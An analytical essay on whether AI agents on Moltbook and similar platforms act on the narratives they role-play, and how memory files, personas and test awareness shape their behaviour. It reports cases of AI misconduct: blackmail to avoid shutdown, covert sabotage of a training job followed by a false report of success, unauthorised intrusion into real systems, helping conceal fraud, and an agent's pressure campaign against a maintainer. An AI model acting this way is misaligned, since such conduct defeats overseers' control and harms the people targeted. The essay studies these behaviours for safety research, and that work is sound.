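# Whether group dynamics turn role-played AI narratives into real coordinated action

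## What do role-play, goals and coordinated action mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so the text it produces can change files, accounts or other systems. Since early 2026, large numbers of agents have been reading and answering one another's messages, and those exchanges have produced religions, manifestos and plots against humans. Some observers read this material as fiction, which language models write fluently, while others see an early form of collective behaviour.

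An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed a strike on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. The strikers would keep working for their owners but switch to open-source models for 24 hours, withholding business from the companies that sell access to AI models. Scott Alexander's *Moltbook* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that the strike had a provisional date of 1 March and that two other agents had offered to join. The three agents wrote the kind of text that strike organisers write, but the text alone does not settle whether they had a goal they would still be pursuing on 1 March or were continuing a familiar story they would drop when the subject changed. The answer may not matter to an owner whose agent really could switch models.

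### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token given a sequence of n tokens, called the context. Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. To make a chatbot, developers add a program that alternates the user's text with the model's, and a preamble, usually hidden from the user, that introduces the character whose lines the model will supply. Further training makes those lines more helpful and less often offensive.

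An agent also has tools. Its context describes each tool and the format for requesting it. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the surrounding software, often called a scaffold, carries it out, for example by running a command, sending an email or editing a calendar. The scaffold then adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The model still only produces text, but this kind of scaffold cannot distinguish a request written in earnest from one written in character. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains that in such a system, natural-language instructions "can ultimately trigger executable operations".

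The state an agent keeps between sessions is also text. OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold behind most agents on Moltbook, stores it in a folder of plain files. According to OpenClaw's *agent workspace* documentation, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds persona, tone and boundaries, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and HEARTBEAT.md holds a checklist for periodic background check-ins. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the scaffold inserts these files into the model's context on every turn, and that the agent can modify its own configuration. OpenClaw's *Memory* page states that the model only "remembers" what gets written to disk.

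*ZoneClaw* (2026), a study of attacks on this kind of memory, describes the context at the start of a session as C₀ = W ∥ u, the saved workspace W joined to the user's instruction u. OpenClaw doesn't label how much authority each item in W has, so an owner's rule, a guess and a line from a story are all loaded as trusted context.

### The simulator view

The role-play reading of agent behaviour goes back to *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus about models with no tools. It argues that a model trained only to predict text has learned the rules by which text unfolds, much as physics describes how the world unfolds. On this view, the model is a simulator and the characters in its text are simulacra. A character can plan, persuade and pursue an aim, but the network has no stake in the outcome and would as readily continue a story whose hero wanted the opposite. Such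 characters "can spontaneously disappear if the scene in the text changes".

This first stage of training scores the model only on how well it predicts the next token in existing text, not on the effects of anything it writes, so it gives the model no incentive to form preferences about consequences. From this, janus drew what the essay calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective, and with any degree of skill up to the model's own limit.

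Shanahan and colleagues illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot has not picked an object, and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character works the same way. At any moment many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range, so the chatbot is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor with a script. They conclude that it is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice beneath the characters.

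According to a footnote in the same paper, the chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user. This matters more for agents than it did for chatbots, because a memory file can commit an agent to a character in the same way. Once the agent's name, temperament and commitments are in every context, regenerating a reply is much less likely to produce a different character.

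Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which are trained only on prediction, and said the effect of further training was unclear. The agents people now run have had a great deal of further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends an updated version of the role-play view, in which prediction teaches the model many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, someone writes the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, ending with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continues with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is the stock goal of rogue AIs in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded any such goal, and think the model probably completed the phrase with what a fictional AI would be hiding.

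It is an open question whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the character it plays. The underlying network may simply run the character and have no aims of its own, or it may have aims that the character hides. So the claim that a model is "role-play all the way down" is better supported for base models than for present-day agents.

### Definitions that predict behaviour

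We can describe the difference between playing a role and pursuing a goal in terms of what we would observe in each case, without taking a view on consciousness.

A *persona* is the character a model presents. The model's training, its instructions and the text in its context determine that character. *Role-play* is behaviour that comes from continuing a character or a story. Such behaviour depends on the cues for the character, so if the paperclip remark was role-play, a different opening phrase should produce no mention of paperclips.

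A *goal* is a disposition to bring about an outcome by varying means, trying another route if one is blocked, and it persists when wording and circumstances change. Marks and colleagues define agency similarly, as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions and acting to realise the preferred states. They report that Claude Opus 4.6, when instructed to maximise profit in a simulated business, pursued it by two quite different means, fixing prices with other sellers and lying in negotiations to cut its costs. However, that goal came from the instructions and may have lasted no longer than the task. A *stable objective* is a goal that one agent keeps across tasks, sessions and framings, so an agent with a stable objective of profit would also pursue profit in later, unrelated tasks.

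Role-play and goals can overlap, because a model that plays a character well will pursue any goal the character has, using different means as needed. Researchers can measure how much the cues can change before the model stops pursuing the goal. Files such as SOUL.md make this harder to measure because they restore the cue on every turn. An agent that brings up a strike every day for a month may have a stable objective, or it may be responding to one line in a file. A researcher can delete the line and see whether the agent still brings up the strike.

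A written persona does not guarantee steady behaviour. In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) divide a persona into a stable core of traits, values and long-lived commitments, and a state that changes with the situation. They warn that without memory, such behaviour may collapse into "episodic improvisation". *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month and found that their behaviour matched their declared personas only weakly, and that the match was weaker the more they interacted.

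The remaining terms apply to groups. A *shared narrative* is an account, which several agents read, repeat and extend, of who the agents are and what is happening. Agents that have read it can be expected to describe new events in its terms. The would-be strikers on Moltbook did this when they treated an accidental outage as a sign that a stoppage was possible. Such a narrative usually sits in a *shared record*, which is any stored text that several agents can read and write, such as a forum, message board or common file.

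*Coordinated action* consists of acts that several agents adjust to one another and that together produce a result. If one agent changes its part, the others should change theirs to fit. This definition is looser than the usual one because it doesn't require a shared goal. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), for instance, describes coordination as communicating, sharing information and dividing tasks to reach a goal. But two agents that work through a common list, each skipping whatever the other has claimed, are adjusting their acts to each other even if neither has a goal beyond its current item. Requiring a shared goal would exclude, by definition, a group that acts together although no member has a stable objective.

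### One sentence, from a chat to a calendar

Alexander tests whether Moltbook is "real" by looking for real causes and real effects, and one of his examples is an agent religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath. A simpler version shows what each part of an agent contributes. Suppose an agent writes "we stop work on Sunday" in a chat where several agents are playing aggrieved workers.

If the agent has neither tools nor memory, the sentence affects only later text in the same chat. For example, the agent may decline a Sunday chore because refusing suits the character. If the reply had been regenerated, it might have named Friday instead of Sunday. The sentence has no further effect after the chat closes, unless a human reader acts on it.

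Now suppose the agent saves the sentence to MEMORY.md without the banter that surrounded it. On Thursday its owner opens a new session about unpaid invoices, and the sentence is loaded into the context again, next to real deadlines. *ZoneClaw* describes the file's purpose as including carrying "ongoing commitments" between sessions. The model has to continue the text in its context plausibly, and nothing there marks the sentence as role-play.

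The file in which the sentence is saved also matters. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) divides an agent's saved state into what the agent can do (capability), who it is (identity) and what it knows (knowledge). In MEMORY.md, the sentence is a piece of knowledge, most relevant when Sunday comes up. If the agent rewrites it in SOUL.md as "I keep Sundays free", it becomes part of the character that the model plays in every task. A lasting account name matters separately, because other agents can quote the promise back to the same agent a week later and prompt it again.

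In the last step, the agent uses a tool to copy its note into a file it shares with a second agent, which manages the owner's calendar and has never seen the chat. When the owner asks the second agent to arrange the coming week, it reads in the note that "we" stop work on Sunday, takes this as an office rule and moves a Sunday server repair to Monday. Moving the repair is *follow-through*, which means action outside a conversation that carries out what was said in it. The second agent could have checked with the owner first. No agent needed a goal of stopping work for this to happen, and the only role the second agent played was that of a competent scheduler.

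### Saying the same thing, influencing one another, acting together

When many agents post about strikes or stop work on the same day, at least three different things may have happened, and observers often confuse them.

The agents may simply be saying the same thing, because copies of one model that receive similar prompts tend to write similar text even if they never interact. *Form Without Function* (2026) separated two shared sources of similarity among agents on Moltbook: the platform's instructions and the underlying models. Posting volume and comment rates shifted when the instructions changed. Uniform vocabulary, a sycophantic tone and near-identical identities persisted, and the study attributes these to the models. Running the agents separately would show whether they still say the same thing without contact.

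*Influence* means that one agent's message makes another behave differently than it otherwise would have. Alexander describes a fairly clear case in Astral Codex Ten. An agent whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times had been writing about *ikhlas* and *riya*, roughly sincerity and showing off, and another prominent agent, Eudaemon_0, built the distinction into its own posts. As far as he could tell, no other agent had done anything like this, so shared training is a poor explanation. *MoltNet* found influence on a larger scale, with early hostile posts in a thread raising the level of conflict in later replies, though a heated topic alone could produce some of that pattern. *Social contagion* is the spread of a belief, persona or behaviour from agent to agent through what they read. It can occur without *escalation*, a group's step-by-step movement towards more extreme claims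 or more consequential acts. The agents in *MoltNet* rarely escalated their quarrels and tended to disengage.

*Acting together* also requires agents to adjust their actions to one another's. If ten agents read "we stop work on Sunday" and each of them stops, they have been influenced and have followed through, and their owners may face a serious outage, but no agent has taken account of what the others were doing. They would be acting together if they checked who had already stopped, or if one of them took over the urgent jobs so that the other nine could stay idle. The size of the disruption is therefore poor evidence of coordination. In the Moltbook strike, three agents switching models on 1 March could mean that three owners had changed the same setting, that all three agents had read one post, or that the agents had agreed on the date and would have moved it if one of them had been unable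 to take part. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the agents' instructions, their memory files and the order in which they read one another's messages.

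## Does it matter whether an agent is role-playing once it can act?

In the Astral Codex Ten post that described the Moltbook strike, Scott Alexander argues that we can mostly stop asking whether agents mean what they write. He thinks it is more useful to ask how their words connect to events outside the conversation. The main objection is that two agents that say and do the same things now may act differently later.

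### Real causes and real effects

Alexander first sets aside whether agents are conscious or care about anything. He writes that we may never find out, and that the answer has no effect on the world. But an observer can check whether an agent's talk has real causes. If an agent posts that it hates its life because its owner has it working on a cryptocurrency site, the observer could look at whether the site exists and whether the agent complains more when the code is full of bugs.

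Even the claim that the agent "hates" something can be partly tested. Suppose the next day the owner tells the agent to make money, and suggests either another crypto site or an online shop. If the earlier complaint reflected something real, the agent should be more likely to pick the shop. Alexander thinks that if obstacles in the project put the agent into an internal state that later steers it away from similar projects, "annoyed" is a natural description of the agent, whether or not it feels anything.

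He then asks whether the role-play has real effects. The Sabbath rule would have one if it held up programmers' projects one day a week. Agents on Moltbook also wrote at length about the horror of losing their memories, and this would have a real effect if it led one of them to build memory software that other people could install.

Alexander imagines a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance Faire, a festival where visitors dress up and act out the past. At each moment the man asks what a real barbarian would do, and he plays the part so faithfully that he recruits a horde, pillages the local bank, defeats the police, overthrows the mayor and installs himself as ruler. Alexander doubts there is any further fact about whether this man is role-playing a warlord or has become one.

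The same reasoning applies to ordinary work. On the simulator view, a chatbot that supplies a pasta recipe is playing a helpful assistant, and the user still gets the recipe. If an agent pretends to write a program, and the program compiles and runs correctly, the agent has written the program. On this view everything an agent does is role-play, so calling an action "only role-play" doesn't show that it is harmless. Shanahan and colleagues conceded much of this in 2023, when they called the distinction between role-play and real action "a little moot" for agents that can affect the world through users or tools such as email.

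Alexander found Moltbook "not too real yet" by his own test, because most of its projects stalled soon after an agent announced them, without attracting a following.

### The argument from prediction

The warlord story ends when the city falls, so it doesn't show what the man does next. A second man at the same Faire might have always wanted to rule the city and be using his costume as cover. On the day of the bank raid, the two would behave identically. If the organisers then closed the Faire, or a police officer explained that the guns were loaded, the first man would probably go home, while the second would probably look for another way to take the city. Closing the Faire is therefore enough to stop only the man who was acting.

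The same difference determines how to fix an agent that keeps stopping work. Deleting a line in SOUL.md should end a role-played strike, but an agent with a goal of stopping work would probably find another way, such as working slowly or asking another agent to cancel its jobs. If training put that goal into the model itself, editing the files won't remove it, and the remaining options are to retrain the model or take away its tools.

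Alexander's crypto example depends on this kind of reasoning. The complaint counts as real because it predicts a choice on another day, when nobody has mentioned hating anything. The warlord example has no such test, so it makes the distinction seem less meaningful than it is.

Experimental evidence suggests that similar acts can lead to different behaviour later. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, this wider change did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Both models had learned to produce essentially the same code, so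 anyone who looked only at the code's effects would have missed the difference between them.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measured how deeply a role affects a model. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, then tested them on false claims the figure would have believed, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores a statement from 0 (typical of false statements) to 1 (typical of true ones). They also challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" and recorded how often it defended the claim.

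A written prompt made Llama 3.3 70B claim the figure's identity every time, but it barely changed what the model represented as true. Training on 300 in-character answers raised the probe score of the false claims by only 0.05, and the model defended those claims 14% of the time. A more thorough method, training the model on a written constitution for the character and on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested a model that had become broadly malicious after narrow training of the insecure-code kind. Its probe score for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it defended false claims 56% of the time.

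A persona in SOUL.md works like the written prompt, so these results give some reason to expect that deleting the persona would remove the behaviour. A character that developers have trained into the model could be much harder to remove. However, the study measured beliefs about matters such as physics, not goals. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, and none of their models spent weeks rereading its own notes.

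### Experiments on belief that a scenario is real

If models misbehave only because they take a situation to be a game, they should behave better when they think it is real. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined this in its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful acts an agent chooses for itself to pursue a goal. Researchers put a model in charge of email at a fictional company. It could learn from the messages that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers cautioned that they had deliberately limited the model's options and forced it to choose between failure and harm (Fortune, 2025).

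In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. According to thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the model used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the deployment was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested.

The result is the opposite of what the game explanation predicts. However, Anthropic did not assign the model the belief that the events were real. The model wrote it down in the same reasoning that led to the threat. A character in a thriller does not usually remark that the events are fictional, so saying "this is real" may have been part of playing the role. The researchers also cautioned that the prompts placed the affair right next to the shutdown, which may have led the model to use it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, draws attention to this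 caveat, which the researchers named after Chekhov's gun, the dramatic rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off.

Researchers can also change the model's apparent belief directly by steering. They record the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the text describes a test, then add or subtract the difference in activity while the model runs. Hua reports that Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with contrasts including "fiction" against "real scenario", and that suppressing awareness of a test sometimes increased misaligned responses. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, an essay posted with notes on Anthropic's system cards, gives figures for three later Claude models in automated behavioural audits. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied steering in both directions to a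 version of Llama.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated research job they could sabotage. They noted the runs in which a model wrote that the situation might be a test.

| Model and behaviour | How researchers separated the cases | More aware of a test | Less aware of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | What the model wrote | 6.5% | 55% |
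| Claude Opus 4.6, misaligned behaviour | Steering against awareness | about 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour | Steering against awareness | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, misaligned behaviour | Steering against awareness | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, self-preservation | Steering towards awareness | 39.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, covert sabotage | What the model wrote | 7 of 12 runs | 4 of 8 runs |

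Most of these models behaved worse when they were less aware of being tested, but the later Claude models changed far less than the 2025 figures suggest. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the increase in bad behavior came mainly from greater cooperation with harmful instructions, which is different from plotting. For Opus 4.7, it came mainly from deception, including invented data. Suppressing awareness barely changed the Llama model's score, perhaps because there was little to suppress. The model had used words suggesting awareness in only 0.8% of its answers. The Gemini split is too small to show whether behavior differed.

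These comparisons also treat "this is a test" as a single belief, but its effect should depend on what the model thinks the test rewards. A model that suspects an ethics test has a reason to behave well, while one that suspects a hacking test may decide that breaking in is the assignment. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in simulated workplaces, therefore codes separately whether an agent calls the situation a test, whether it works out which behavior the test rewards, and whether it regards the people as unreal. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced some of the conditions of the July 2026 attack, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in a constructed capability test, which prompted it to try methods outside the task's limits.

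Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, suggest that some models misbehave in tests because they infer that safety researchers would find it interesting. That would be role-play for a particular audience, but it could continue in real use. When Baek and colleagues told models that they were deployed with real users, the models still classified 15% to 55% of the situations as evaluations. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points.

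Baek and colleagues also examined the internal features of one model, GPT-OSS-20B. When the prompt said the conversation was monitored, features linked to how someone would rate the model's answer were 75% more active, while features linked to getting caught were only 7% more active. The absolute changes were small, and Baek and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot distinguish a wish to please researchers from deliberate scheming.

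Test awareness has already made some experiments hard to use. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested, according to a passage from the system card that Willison quotes. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic also translated internal activity into readable text during simulated blackmail tests, and that the text sometimes indicated that a model recognised the test without saying so.

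Accidents have provided a more realistic test. Anthropic has identified four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations of the models' hacking ability. Fortune (2026) describes three of them. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but an evaluation partner had misconfigured the setup, and Claude searched for its target on the open internet. It then broke into real systems using basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

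After an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. If it had been attacking only because it believed the targets were simulated, the edit should have made more difference. The result shows that making the stakes clearer is an unreliable way to end the behaviour. It does not show that the model had a lasting goal of its own, since it still had an assigned target to find.

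### When a plot becomes feasible

Some agents on Moltbook were writing fairly good imitations of evil plots, and Alexander suspects that if the agents became more competent, the fake plotting would converge on real plotting. But developers train these models not to carry out real plots, and he leaves open whether that training would hold. The agents might step back once a plot could work, and say that the game was fun but they do not actually want to rob a bank. Or an unusual setting, such as a forum where everyone is a lobster, might be so unlike the chats used in safety training that the training stops working.

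The sabotage experiment by Lynch and colleagues is relevant because the character came from stored text and the opportunity for sabotage was real within the simulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro began a new session as the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project. Its instructions said it had worked there for two months, and it found objections under its own name in the team's old messages. The team planned to train a model in a way that would remove its representations of introspection, and Gemini had objected that this would stop the model from saying it withdrew consent. The project lead had overruled Gemini and restricted its posting rights.

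Gemini wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. It found that the training program would load a local file without checking its contents, so it put a file of zeros in that location. The job ran for three hours, changed nothing that mattered and appeared to succeed. Gemini reported success. It admitted the substitution only when the project lead asked directly whether anyone had made unlisted changes.

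This behaviour fits the definition of a goal, at least within one session, because when Gemini met an obstacle, it found another way to pursue the same outcome. But the aim came from the character it was playing, whose grievance the researchers had written. On this evidence, Alexander's suspicion is at least partly right, since a model can become more resourceful on a character's behalf when an opportunity appears.

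Most models given the same backstory did not do this. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the job in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while ten other models did so in none of their 200 runs. Many of those ten interfered without permission but told the team. Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini, so the figures do not rank the models fairly. They do indicate that the story alone does not determine what happens, and that a model's training affects whether it carries out a plot and whether it hides what it did.

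A model may also stop too late. In another of their simulations, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors about a payment to himself and then deleted the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory, involving an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. After a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. A wronged programmer is a familiar character, so the agent would have written much the same article whether it was playing that character or holding a grudge. Knowing whether it had saved the quarrel in its memory would help predict whether it would do this again.

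### What memory adds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can take an "intentional stance" towards a system, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires where that helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, applies this idea to language models. He writes that when an assistant makes a plan and carries it out with tools, "there is little to distinguish role play from authenticity", because the emails it sends and the purchases it makes are real.

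Shanahan does not grant such an agent desires of its own. If it says it wants to survive, he still calls that mere role-play, because it has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory. But he adds that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap. An agent with a MEMORY.md file has a crude version of both. From the intentional stance, the question is then whether attributing a wish to the agent predicts what it will do across many sessions, including those unrelated to the wish.

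In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Best Of Moltbook*, Alexander observed that the agents were in some sense playing themselves, each portraying an AI agent with its own real work and experiences. He wondered whether a sufficiently faithful portrayal of oneself turns into a true self. The agent's real circumstances cue this role, such as working for someone and losing its context between sessions, and an owner cannot delete those the way they could delete a pirate persona.

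In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He argues that each is best understood as a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread, rather than as the model or the hardware. On this view, much of an OpenClaw agent's identity would be in its saved text. Two agents running on the same model could then have different quasi-desires, and editing an agent's memory file would change the agent itself.

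Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that knowing the Assistant's traits helps predict how it will act in untested situations. How far that holds for an agent with memory depends on whether the network has aims beyond the character's. If it has none, developers and owners can concentrate on the character and the files that shape it. If training has produced a mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, the system could pursue engagement even if no single character wanted it. Correcting one persona would then leave that mechanism in place.

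They also describe "narrative agency", in which the model continues a whole story that has its own direction. The Assistant could be sincerely helpful at first and become corrupt later, like the hero of *Breaking Bad*, without having planned to. Saved memories make this more plausible. A month of notes about broken promises and ignored objections reads like the opening of a revenge story, which the model has to continue each morning.

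One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that a trained character's preferences can affect text the character isn't speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would give Claude a harmless probability problem, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the version of the model trained only on prediction typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Further training had therefore created the preference, which is hard to describe as staying in character because it affected what the model wrote in the user's voice.

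### Excuses and predictions

Role-playing does little to excuse the harm an agent causes. Shanahan and colleagues observed that it would be "little consolation" to someone tricked into sending real money to learn that the agent was only playing a part. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI applies the concept of *mens rea*, the guilty mind that separates a crime from an innocent mistake, to the blackmail experiments and reaches a similar conclusion. Without deciding whether the models have "true" intentions, it argues that their behavior is best explained by the threat of replacement and the incentives this creates for a goal-seeking agent.

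Developers can offer a more specific excuse, that the agent believed nothing was real. Anthropic described its hacking incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The essay *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* accepts that an honest mistake differs from a bad goal, but argues that a model that consistently forms convenient false beliefs is misaligned if those beliefs lead to serious harm. This seems right for agents with tools. If an agent decides that its target is simulated whenever a task requires breaking in, the target's owners need protection from that habit as much as from malice.

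Knowing whether an agent is role-playing still helps whoever has to stop it. Telling the agent that the stakes are real is a weak test, since models often disbelieve such statements and Claude Mythos 5 continued anyway. A more informative test is to remove the suspected role-play cue from every file the agent reads, run the same task again, and then block the route it used before. If the behaviour stops once the cue is gone, cleaning the files may be enough. If the agent finds a new route without the cue, it should lose access to its tools while its developers look for the cause in the task or the model.

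## Have agents on social networks acted on the stories they tell?

Moltbook is the largest public collection of stories that agents have told one another. Outsiders can read the posts, compare the timestamps and look for consequences elsewhere, but they cannot remove a role-play cue and rerun an agent's task, because each agent's files are on its owner's computer. The available evidence suggests that Moltbook's agents founded many movements but acted on very few of them, and that people were probably involved in most of the exceptions.

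### How Moltbook works

Matt Schlicht, a technologist, launched the site on 28 January 2026, according to *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The site works like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. People can read everything, but the rules allow only agents to post.

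An owner connects an OpenClaw agent to Moltbook by installing the site's "skill", a text file of instructions. According to *Form Without Function*, the agent then adds Moltbook to its heartbeat check-ins. At each check-in, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Agents checked in about every four hours at launch and every 30 minutes from 5 February. CAIS's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* describes the agents as deciding autonomously whether to post. That is fair for a single check-in, but Moltbook's operators wrote the checklist and could change it for every agent at once.

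Owners also shape what their agents write. In the first days, Alexander searched Twitter for the prompts people were using and found only four people or agents willing to discuss them. The prompts were mostly variants of "be crazy" or "go viral". Lai, Woemmel and colleagues later surveyed 53 owners for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026). Fifty had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. One man they interviewed started his agent on food affordability, then broadened the topic to finance when its replies became repetitive. Another talked to his agent at length about books that had influenced him. The survey covered only owners whose agents wrote differently from other agents, so typical owners may do much less.

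People could also post without using an agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Reporters at 404 Media found that the exposed system let people post as any agent they liked. Some famous posts never appeared on the site, and Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake.

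A manifesto on Moltbook may therefore have been typed by a person, written by an agent on a person's instructions, or written by an agent because of its persona and the feed. The text looks the same in all three cases. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public traces alone cannot show how much the agents' own decisions drive their posts.

Even the number of people involved is uncertain. *Form Without Function* examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, found only eight that controlled more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Wiz had counted every registered agent, most of which never posted, so the two figures describe different populations. The X figure also does not rule out bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 98.8% still had the default picture and the median had no followers, which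 is typical of throwaway accounts. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found signs of common control, such as numbered names or duplicate text, in 13.7% of agents. The largest operation posted one cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names.

### The shutdown as an experiment

Li, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to separate human from agent activity by timing. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who steps in should disturb them. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean:

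CoV = σ / μ

Li measured how irregularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. If an agent's posts come 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours apart, the mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 1 hour, so the coefficient is 0.25. If three gaps last six minutes each and the fourth lasts 15.7 hours, the mean is still 4 hours but the coefficient is about 1.7. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts over fourteen days, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

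The security breach made it possible to check these labels. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login credentials before restarting on 3 February. No agent could post again until its owner reconnected it. Hands-on owners should notice an outage soonest, so their agents should return first. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

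This is decent evidence that irregular posting goes with an attentive owner, but much weaker evidence about who wrote any particular post. The study also has several problems. The 36.9% comes from Li's first version, which used a shorter period and a lower threshold for inclusion. Li repeats the comparison in the revised version but says elsewhere in it that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did because they needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the credential reset the experiment depends on. The dates are also inconsistent. The methods section of the first version has the outage starting on 31 January, which would make it 68 hours long, while a start on 1 February would make it 44. Li also counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been down all day.

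Regular timing is an imperfect sign of autonomy, because agents can post irregularly without human prompting. The change from four-hourly to half-hourly check-ins fell in the middle of Li's fourteen days. An agent that left ten gaps of exactly four hours between its posts and then forty of exactly half an hour would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.2. Li's method would label it human-influenced, even though its posting was entirely mechanical. *Form Without Function* examined the posts and comments of the 100 most active agents still running in March and found 99 of them irregular. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for anyone to have prompted them one by one.

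In Li's best-known result, none of six viral themes, including the religion and the anti-human manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six originators had posted enough to classify. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random will include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), so the result is weak evidence about where these themes came from.

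Li also found that every theme took up a smaller share of posts after the restart. Anti-human content fell the most, from 0.43% to 0.06%, which Li interprets as a sign that it depended on human effort. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's skill file, fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, a steeper drop than Crustafarianism's. So a decline after the restart doesn't show which themes people were writing.

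### Two religions

An agent called Memeothy founded Crustafarianism, or the Church of Molt, on 29 January. Its theology is based on lobsters and shedding shells. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first 64 agents to join became prophets, who could add verses to its scripture. By 5 February, Zhang and colleagues counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the church's submolt.

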